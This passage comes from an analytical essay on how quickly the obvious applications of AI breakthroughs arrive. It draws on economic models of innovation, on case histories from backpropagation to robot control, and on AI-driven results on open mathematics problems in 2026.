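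But a constant share is an optimistic assumption. According to the same essay, the economist Charles Jones supposes that the quality of combinations follows a bell curve, so the current best becomes harder to beat as it improves. A researcher starting at the average needs two tries to find something better. At one standard deviation above average it takes about six, and at five more than three million. The number of possible combinations also grows explosively, and in Jones's model the two effects cancel, giving steady exponential growth. This requires researchers to sort through the combinations without effort. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that even AI could keep doing this indefinitely, since there are eventually too many possibilities for any searcher. By the essay's count, 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

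Songyuan Teng of Yale asks whether recombining existing ideas crowds out fundamentally new ones or a growing supply of combinations can sustain progress. Economists have not settled the question.

### Stepping stones

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a program that invents logic circuits, which turn patterns of zeros and ones into other patterns. Most runs began with one component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step the program wired together up to 12 existing components at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit came closer to one of those functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same work with fewer components, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

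Within 250,000 steps, the program had found circuits as complicated as one that adds two 4-bit numbers (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Progress came in clusters. After the program found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. This resembles a breakthrough and its obvious applications, except that the program found OR by random wiring, as it did every other circuit.

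Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit, from the list of functions. Without it, the program did not find a circuit for adding two 2-bit numbers within a million steps. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, so the 2-bit adder was in the closure from the beginning, but nothing on the shortened list made the program keep the intermediate designs that led to it.

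An AI application could be stuck for the same reason. It might need no further breakthrough, only an intermediate tool that nobody has found worth building. Demand also affects the speed of the search. When Arthur and Polak reduced the list to functions useful for addition, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder. The program also did much worse when the goals were arbitrary functions without a repeating pattern, and often did not reach them. Real engineers do not wire parts together at random, so these step counts cannot be converted into years.

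Tria and colleagues modelled Kauffman's adjacent possible with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for something a person could do or make. At each step someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes familiar things more likely to recur. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn, because one new thing makes others possible.

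If ν is less than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after N draws grows roughly as N^(ν/ρ). For example, if ν is half of ρ, a hundred times as many draws yield ten times as many colours. If ν is greater than ρ, the number grows in proportion to N. New colours never run out in either case. Capability closure corresponds to an urn that gains new colours only after a breakthrough, so ordinary draws eventually turn up every colour in it.

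The researchers compared the urn model with records of Wikipedia edits, words in texts, tags on websites and songs people played online. New items kept appearing in all four, but at a declining rate. Related events also clustered in time more than in shuffled versions of the records, as one would expect if one novelty leads to another. However, a song can be new to a listener without being new to the world, so the evidence is only suggestive about technology. The records also show only what people did, not how many other possibilities were open at the time.

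### Waiting for complements

Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, have another explanation for delay. *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) defines these technologies as ones that have uses in many industries, continue to improve, and make innovation by their users more productive. Users must invent complements before they see most of the benefit. An electric motor, for instance, is worth more to a factory whose owners have redesigned the building and the work around it.

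A software company may not build a tool for hospitals until hospitals have reorganised their records, and the hospitals may see no reason to reorganise until the tool exists. Each side's investment makes the other's more valuable, but neither receives the full benefit of its own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late". Both sides move even more slowly because each has difficulty forecasting what the other will do.

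Even when everyone is willing, an application takes longer to appear if it needs several complementary inputs rather than one. Suppose it needs four, and each takes a year on average, with a constant rate of completion. If people develop them independently and at the same time, all four will be ready after 2.1 years on average, by the same sum as before. If work on each can start only when the previous one is finished, they will take four years on average.

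*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models how new general-purpose technologies affect a whole economy. Each one leads people to invest in complements, but it affects output only once enough of these exist. Output and productivity therefore grow slowly at first, or even fall, before growth picks up. The need for complements delays working products and widespread use much more than first demonstrations, since a researcher can show that a medical application works without reorganising a hospital to use it.

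### What data could contradict

These explanations predict different patterns in the dates when applications arrive:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, parallel teams | The share still missing halves at regular intervals, and more teams shorten them | Half the list arrives in months, but a quarter is missing years later |
| Unequal difficulty or effort | A fast start, then a long trickle without new methods | Late arrivals were no harder than early ones and had as many teams |
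| A shared missing input | Arrivals bunch together after the input appears | Applications arrive before the input does |
| Weitzman's recombination | Once candidates are plentiful, output follows research spending | Spending rises but the share of combinations that work collapses |
| Arthur and Polak's stepping stones | Complex applications follow simpler ones that people had a reason to build | Complex applications regularly appear without them |
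| The urn of Tria and colleagues | Unlisted uses continue to appear in related clusters | Unlisted uses stop until the next breakthrough |
| General-purpose technologies | Users with complements in place benefit first | Users without them benefit just as early |

The evidence against the urn is what capability closure predicts.

The hardest distinction to draw is between an application that is merely difficult and one that needs a further breakthrough. An application with a success rate of 10 per cent per year has a 37 per cent chance of still being missing after ten years, and by then somebody may well have made another breakthrough. If the application then arrives, we can't tell from the dates alone whether it needed the later breakthrough.

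## Case histories of AI methods

The papers behind the dates often show why an application came late. If the old method works once it has faster computers or more data, a complementary input was missing. If the newer method would have worked with the old computers and data, an idea was missing. Some applications lacked both, and some were possible earlier but nobody tried them.

The AI methods with well-documented histories are mostly the ones that spread, so they are a biased sample. In October 2017, four months after the transformer appeared, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published a network built from "capsules", groups of units that represent an object's position and angle as well as its presence. It did very well on overlapping handwritten digits, but it found few uses, and hardly anyone now counts it as a breakthrough. If it had succeeded, its applications would probably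 look obvious today.

Historians also list a method's uses in hindsight, so they find the ones that worked. Including belief propagation, self-driving cars and robots helps because they are known for slow progress, but it only partly corrects this bias. We can learn from case histories how long particular applications took and why, but not what share of a breakthrough's obvious applications arrived on time.

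### Backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates how each adjustable number in a many-layered network affects the network's errors. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, so a single pass covers the whole network.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) demonstrated backpropagation only on toy problems. One network learned to detect whether a row of six ons and offs was symmetrical. Another learned 100 of the 104 relationships in two family trees and correctly inferred the other four. The method became widely known in 1986, but it was not new. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core calculation in 1970.

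Real applications followed quickly. In 1987 Alexander Waibel and colleagues trained a network to tell apart the spoken sounds b, d and g. It was right 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the standard method. The next year, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a network trained on simulated pictures of roads, steered a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre wooded path on a university campus.

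Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Their system had an error rate of 1 per cent when it rejected the 9 per cent of digits it classified with least confidence. In *Deep Neural Nets*, Karpathy writes that a companion paper from the same year is, as far as he knows, the earliest real-world application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. But postal contractors had already done the difficult work of finding the postcode on each envelope and separating its digits. Faulty separation caused about half the system's errors.

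Within three years, researchers had first demonstrated three uses that people had long wanted. A practitioner in 1986 may not have expected them to work. Le Cun and colleagues found that the method performed far better on a large, real task than its results on small artificial problems suggested, so someone who judged it by the family-tree task would have been too pessimistic.

### From digits to photographs

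The postcode reader was a convolutional network. Each of its filters used the same weights across the whole image, so the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters to learn. Weight sharing had already appeared in a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network with a similar layout around 1980. The convolutional network was therefore itself close to an obvious application of backpropagation.

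Bank machines were reading cheques with convolutional networks by 1996, but recognising photographs took much longer. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

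A lack of computing power was certainly one reason for the 23-year gap between the 1989 network and AlexNet. Training the 1989 network for 30 passes through 9,840 images took three days on a workstation. AlexNet needed about 700 million multiplications per image and 90 passes through 1.2 million images, roughly 2.6 million times as much arithmetic. Training it on the 1989 workstation would have taken more than 20,000 years.

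A result from 2010 also gives direct evidence that old methods improved with new equipment. Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain layered network with ordinary backpropagation and got an error rate of 0.35 per cent on a standard set of handwritten digits, a record at the time. They credited the network's large size, distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards that sped up the arithmetic.

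AlexNet did use some newer ideas. A simpler type of unit made a small test network learn about six times faster, and a technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training, stopped the network from memorising its examples. These ideas mattered, but a factor of six is small compared with 2.6 million. The labelled photographs were also missing until Jia Deng and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, and the wait from then was three years.

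Speech recognition has a similar history. Neural networks could classify a few speech sounds in 1987, and researchers began combining them with older speech models in about 1990. But it was 2011 before Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu used a deep network to cut the share of wrong words in transcripts of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Their system had more layers and many more categories of sound than the earlier ones, and was trained on 309 hours of speech.

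After AlexNet, researchers quickly applied convolutional networks to other tasks. Object detection, an obvious application, took about a year. In November 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues ran a network on about 2,000 candidate rectangles in each picture and beat the previous best detection score by more than 30 per cent. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace determined whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35 per cent accuracy, almost as well as people do. Facebook trained it on 4.4 million labelled faces, which few other organisations could have collected.

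### Games

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Deep reinforcement learning uses a many-layered network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After each move, training shifts the estimate for that action towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new situation.

In December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which one method learned to play seven video games from screen pixels. It beat earlier programs at six and an expert human at three. Less than two years later, in October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui at Go. According to the AlphaGo paper, people had thought this was at least a decade away, so the application came quickly but had not been obvious.

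AlphaGo combined convolutional networks, games against itself and tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game. Earlier game programs had used each of these. The combination could be called a breakthrough or very good engineering, and AlphaGo's success is consistent with either description. It seems clear that the Atari method alone would not have been enough.

Go took more than 20 years, rather than two, if the count starts from TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. In the early 1990s it learned to play at close to the level of the best humans, using a small network and games against itself. Chess, draughts and Go were the natural next targets, but attempts to apply the same method to them did much worse. Many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore.

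Even among Atari games, progress on some was slow. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, and in a 2015 test DeepMind's program scored zero. No program beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual set until DeepMind's Agent57 in March 2020, which used extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations and other changes to the training. More computing power helped, but the delay was mostly due to the lack of an idea, because a program that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from.

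### Generated images

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in June 2014. One network produces images from random numbers while another learns to tell them from real photographs, and the first adjusts its output until the second can no longer tell them apart. The earliest images were blurry digits and tiny faces. Within two years, Scott Reed and colleagues had generated small pictures of birds and flowers from written descriptions. In October 2017, Tero Karras and colleagues produced convincing faces 1,024 pixels wide by training on small images first and then adding layers for finer detail.

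Realistic text could easily have been on a 2014 list of obvious applications too, but GANs failed at it. The usual way of passing corrections from one network to the other relies on small adjustments, which are possible with pixels but not with words, since a word can only be swapped for another word. Researchers found workarounds, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), by Massimo Caccia and colleagues, found that ordinary models trained to predict the next word did better in a fair comparison. Realistic text came a few years after 2014, from a different method.

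Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in March 2015. Training adds random noise to an image in many small steps until the image is destroyed, and a network learns to reverse each step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The method drew little attention for about four years. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon generated good images with a closely related approach in 2019, and in June 2020 *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, presented images that rivalled those of the best generative adversarial networks (GANs).

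Computing power does not explain the gap. Ho and colleagues trained their model on small images in about 11 hours, using Google's specialised chips. Judging by peak speeds, a single fast graphics card from 2015 would have taken about a month, and eight would have taken less than four days.

Their experiments also suggest how much of the improvement came from a new idea. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, their network scored 13.2 with essentially the older training objective, slightly better than the 14.7 of BigGAN, a leading model of 2018. A simplified objective, which trains the network to predict the noise and puts more weight on the noisier steps, lowered the score to 3.2. So somebody willing to try a modern image network with the older objective could have matched BigGAN, and the rest of the improvement came from a modest new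 idea. In the meantime, most people who wanted to generate images were working on GANs.

Once diffusion models worked, other uses came quickly. Two groups had used them to generate speech by September 2020, and OpenAI's researchers used them to outperform GANs at generating varied photographs in May 2021. Image generators that work from a written description reached the public in 2022, with Midjourney's open beta in July and Stable Diffusion in August. These generators needed hundreds of millions of captioned images and networks that relate text to pictures. Stable Diffusion also ran the process on a compressed version of the image, which reduced the computation enough for a home computer to handle.

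### Transformers

Capability closure was fastest for the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it for translation in June 2017. By January 2018 another Google team was using one to write Wikipedia-style articles from source documents, and in February transformers were generating small images. In September 2018 Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang and colleagues published *Music Transformer*, which composed piano pieces about a minute long. It needed a way to save memory, because a minute of piano can contain thousands of events. Transformers did not beat the best older networks at labelling photographs until 2020, for the reasons already discussed.

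Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, so a practitioner could have named proteins as an application of transformers as soon as transformers worked on text. In April 2019 Alexander Rives and colleagues trained a transformer on 250 million protein sequences and found that it had learned information about the proteins' structure and function.

In November 2020, three years and five months after the transformer, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted proteins' three-dimensional shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. It relied on comparisons between related proteins and on tens of thousands of known structures, which biologists had been depositing in a public database since the 1970s. But when John Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, they found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy, and several of these were new. Predicting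 protein structures was probably not an obvious application of the transformer, although learning something useful from protein sequences was.

### Gallager's decoding algorithm

In 1962 Robert Gallager published a method for correcting errors in messages sent over a noisy channel. The sender adds extra digits so that each of many small groups of digits has an even sum. The receiver starts with a probability that each digit is a 1, then uses each group to revise each member's probability based on the others'. Repeating this usually recovers the original message.

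The same procedure, now called belief propagation, works on many other problems in which uncertain facts bear on one another, such as diagnosing a disease from symptoms. Judea Pearl proposed it for such problems in 1982, without knowing of Gallager's version. Pearl wanted exact answers, so he confined it to networks without loops, whereas Gallager had accepted approximate answers on networks with loops. The most useful form turned out to be a generalisation of both, which gives approximate answers to all sorts of problems. It was 1996 before Radford Neal, who was working on Gallager's codes with David MacKay, recognised that the two methods were the same.

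The delay in error correction was at least partly because computers in the 1960s were too slow to decode long messages this way. Slow computers do not explain the delay in reasoning about probabilities, since small problems of that kind need only pencil and paper, and social scientists had been collecting suitable data since the 19th century. The idea was in print, but in a journal that people with those problems had no reason to read.

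This case is hard to classify under capability closure. The application was not obvious, since hardly any engineer in 1962 would have listed medical diagnosis as a use for an error-correcting code, but it didn't need a large new idea either. It needed somebody who knew both subjects, or a very patient reader of the literature, and AI systems may now be able to do that reading.

### Self-driving cars

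ALVINN steered a van in 1988. In 1995, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a car, working the pedals while newer software did 98 per cent of the steering. Driverless cars did not arrive within ten years, though someone who saw those demonstrations could reasonably have expected them to. In 2004, the U.S. defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for completing a 142-mile desert course, and no vehicle got as far as eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year.

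In 2016 researchers at Nvidia returned to Pomerleau's approach. They replaced his small 1988 network with a convolutional network and trained it on about 72 hours of recorded driving. The new network steered on ordinary roads about 98 per cent of the time. That is good for a demonstration, but a person would still have to take over for more than a minute in an hour's drive.

In October 2015, one of Google's cars carried a blind passenger, Steve Mahan, through Austin, Texas, in the first ride on public roads with nobody on board who could take over. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The car and the taxis relied on laser sensors and detailed maps as well as neural networks descended from AlexNet.

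Driverless cars were delayed partly because companies needed evidence that they were safe. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. To be 95 per cent confident that its driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years. Less serious crashes can provide evidence sooner. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would have had.

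The obvious application in 1988 was probably using a neural network to keep a vehicle on the road, which had already been done. Driving through a city also requires predicting what pedestrians will do and handling situations that no training example covered. This took better sensors, far more data, the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and many years of work on rare events. Driverless taxis arrived eight years after that breakthrough, despite enormous funding and many competent teams. A defender of capability closure can cite the need for a further breakthrough, but that doesn't explain the eight years that followed it.

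### Language models as agents

In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published *ReAct*, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning (as in chain-of-thought prompting) and taking actions such as searching Wikipedia. Programmers could connect the same loop to almost any software, and in the spring of 2023 thousands of them did. The obvious applications included agents that would shop, do research or write programs.

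Most early AI agents did not work. In July 2023 Shuyan Zhou and colleagues tested agents on realistic tasks in copies of ordinary websites. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14 per cent of the tasks, while people completed 78 per cent. That October Carlos Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 real software problems from public projects, and the best model fixed 2 per cent of them. By December 2024 OpenAI's o3 was solving 72 per cent of a smaller set that people had checked for fairness. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with videos of it formatting legal documents and navigating the Texas vehicle-licensing website (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

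The agent loop changed much less than the models used in it. Better instructions and tools helped, but agents improved mainly because newer models make far fewer mistakes. Much of that reduction in mistakes came from training on tasks with checkable answers, which Abram counted as a substantive change of method. If this training was routine engineering, the agents of 2023 were obvious applications that took about two years to realise, but if it was a breakthrough, they still needed a new idea.

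### Robots

Connecting a language model to a robot was also an early idea. In April 2022 researchers at Google introduced SayCan, which used a language model to break a request into steps. In Williams's example, a robot asked to clean up a spill first has to get a rag. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which was the harder problem. Google tackled it the next year with RT-2, taking a language model that could already interpret images and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the position and rotation of the gripper. The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, too few for many tasks.

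Robots probably lacked data more than anything else. Abel (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the internet has far more text than recordings of hands gripping screws. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a designer of challenges for humanoid robots said that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence managed both without one, using only cameras and more demonstrations.

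Some tasks remain harder than others even with more data. In DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, released in mid-2026, a robot hand succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on 10 November. DeepMind used another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate thousands of simulated trials for the robots to practise on. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a test on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

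This is a first demonstration under real conditions, but not yet a working product, and DeepMind calls it a proof of concept. Abel notes that human workers do the job almost without errors. If the 96 per cent refers to single brackets and failures are independent, all 20 brackets in a tray would be right only 44 per cent of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line.

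General-purpose models have meanwhile become surprisingly good at controlling robots. Anthropic found that older models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a pre-trained controller. GPT-6 Astra can specify exactly where a gripper should go. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by its fifth attempt it had produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

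More systematic tests also show fast progress. The robotics company XDOF runs each of 16 tasks 30 times on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before on that test.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 final attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes reached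 the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Speed is the other obstacle. Astra stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models as robot controllers, lists slow internet connections and doubtful reliability as further limits, though its author suspects that people will overcome them.

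*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold. In August, the year-long stall would have looked to forecasters like good evidence that precise movement needed a further breakthrough. The new models may contain one, or they may have improved because of more computing power and data. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how OpenAI and Anthropic trained them.

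### The waits compared

The table gives approximate lags to a first demonstration, except for public image generators, which were working products.

| Method | Application | First demonstration | Lag | What the wait was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallager's decoding (1962) | Reasoning about probabilities in general | 1982 | 20 years | Someone to see the wider use |
| Backpropagation (1986) | Telling a few speech sounds apart | 1987 | 1 year | Routine work |
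| Backpropagation | Steering a van along a path | 1988 | 2 years | Routine work |
| Backpropagation | Reading handwritten postcodes | 1989 | 3 years | Real data, a network suited to images |
| Backpropagation | Much better transcripts of phone calls | 2011 | 25 years | Computing power, data |
| Backpropagation | A car on public roads with no driver | 2015 | 29 years | Sensors, data, reliability, later networks |
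| Convolutional networks (1989) | Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | 2012 | 23 years | Computing power, labelled photographs |
| AlexNet (2012) | Much better object detection | 2013 | 1 year | Routine work |
| AlexNet | Matching faces almost as well as people | 2014 | 2 years | Labelled faces |
| Deep reinforcement learning (2013) | Beating a professional at Go | 2015 | 2 years | Combination with tree search |
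| Deep reinforcement learning | Beating the human score in 57 Atari games | 2020 | 6 years | Ideas about exploration |
| GANs (2014) | Large, realistic faces | 2017 | 3 years | A better way to train |
| GANs | Realistic text | None that beat word prediction | – | Another method got there |
| Diffusion models (2015) | Images as good as those from GANs | 2020 | 5 years | Attention, a modest idea |
| Diffusion models | Public image generators | 2022 | 7 years | Captioned images, lower cost |
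| Transformers (2017) | Long articles | 2018 | 7 months | Routine work |
| Transformers | Small images | 2018 | 8 months | Routine work |
| Transformers | A minute of piano music | 2018 | 15 months | A way to save memory |
| Transformers | Learning from protein sequences | 2019 | 2 years | Routine work |
| Transformers | Near-experimental protein structures | 2020 | 3 years | Several new ideas |
| Language models planning for robots (2022) | A general model moving the gripper well | 2026 | 4 years | Better models, for reasons not fully known |
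| Language-model agents (2022) | Fixing most of a set of software problems | 2024 | 2 years | Training on checkable tasks |

These lags depend heavily on the starting date. Counting only from when the complementary inputs existed cuts the lag for sorting photographs from 23 years to three. For diffusion models this makes no difference, because the necessary computers and images already existed in 2015. Either generating good pictures was an obvious application that took five years to realise, or a competent practitioner who read the 2015 paper would not have expected it. Nobody seems to have asked practitioners at the time what they expected.

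## Tests against lists of targets drawn up in advance

People have sometimes written their targets down first, usually for reasons unrelated to capability closure. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, AI researchers publish benchmarks, and forecasters ask experts when they expect future achievements. A list that predates the method is the best test available, because nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

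These lists still fall short of the ideal, which would be a list of a particular breakthrough's obvious applications, drawn up by practitioners. A mathematical problem becomes famous because mathematicians care about the answer, whether or not they expect a known method to solve it. The lists are therefore good evidence of how many targets AI reached and how quickly, but weaker evidence of whether anyone could have predicted which targets it would reach.

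### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of test unusually well because its problems are stated exactly, a proof is either correct or not, and solving a problem doesn't require institutions such as hospitals to reorganise first.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a single internal model produced the results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and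 a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

The 9 per cent includes partial progress. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, which is 6 per cent of those it attempted. It solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

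All of these are first demonstrations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expected some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had explained neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The figure of 4,000 gives at least a rough idea of the failure rate. The missing explanation of the procedure matters more for capability closure, because without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, outsiders can't tell which breakthrough led to the results or how long ago it happened.

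A success rate also means little unless one knows how hard the problems were. In October 2025, Rozhon gave about 50 open problems to GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, and got "a few results I consider nontrivial" (*ai examples*, 2025). That could easily mean three or four results, or 6 to 8 per cent, which is about the same share as a year later, though the 2025 problems were far easier. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement, and the fall to 9 per cent may only reflect harder problems.

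Often the number of targets attempted is unknown. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1 to 5 per cent of those attempted.

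*About FrontierMath* explains that the research group Epoch AI keeps a fixed list of open problems partly to supply this missing number. Mathematicians advised on how significant each problem is. By August, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, and mostly the less interesting ones, according to the same comment at Understanding AI. Even a fixed list needs a fixed scoring rule, but Epoch AI's *open problems* records a change on 16 September, when the group added the label "human + AI" for problems that people had solved by closely directing an AI system. Until then it had credited those solutions to humans, although it thought many of them would not have happened without AI.

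*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked when each was resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December 2026, a rate of 64 a year. That is more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The previous record for a single year was four.

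Ranking targets by mentions keeps the analyst's opinions out of the list. The ranking is fair only if the mentions predate the solutions, because people write more about a problem once somebody has solved it.

| List | Who or what chose the problems | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozhon, October 2025 | One researcher | About 50 | A few |
| Epoch AI, by August 2026 | Epoch AI, advised by mathematicians | 50 | 3 |
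| OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI | About 4,000 | About 234, plus special cases of about 100 |
| djbinder, six months to early December 2026 | Number of mentions in papers | 100 | 32 |

### Which problems AI solved

The figures do not support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A fast machine might be expected to do well at this, because it can test a great many numbers and one failure is enough to refute a statement about all whole numbers. But among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of OpenAI's release, 78 of 372.

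Some of AI's earlier successes in mathematics came on problems that had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Until the summer of 2026, its best results were answers to questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of them short and easy to state, and specialists had spent little time on a good number of them. These neglected questions are like the applications in the earlier model that have only one team each, which arrive late even though they aren't hard. Neglect can't explain djbinder's 32 problems, which were chosen because they are the ones mathematicians write about most.

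A problem's fame may even have helped OpenAI's model make progress on it. Leech and colleagues count 90 of OpenAI's results among the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models ranked that list by comparing problems in pairs for importance, taking account of fame and influence on other fields. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model made progress on 18 per cent of them and only about 8 per cent of the rest. If important problems were simply harder, we would expect the opposite. A likely reason is that a famous problem has a large literature of partial results, which gives a model more to combine. But Leech and colleagues made their count after the results were known, and ProofAtlas revises its list. The current edition has the same date as OpenAI's release, so a careful test would use an earlier one.

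Several mathematicians recognised the techniques in OpenAI's solutions. Roman Sauer, whose comment appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about the long-run behaviour of changing systems. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the result. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers in solving two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart". The model found both uses in a single batch of work, whereas it took 20 years for anyone to see the wider use of Gallager's decoding algorithm.

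According to Epoch AI's description of its list, even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. If that also holds for most of the October results, those theorems were already in the closure of mathematicians' own methods, yet people had failed to reach them for decades. This would fit the explanation that there are too many combinations to try, and would count against the idea that a result still missing after a long search must need a new idea. But Sauer called the two solutions "deeply creative", so the line between combining old techniques and inventing new ones is debatable here too.

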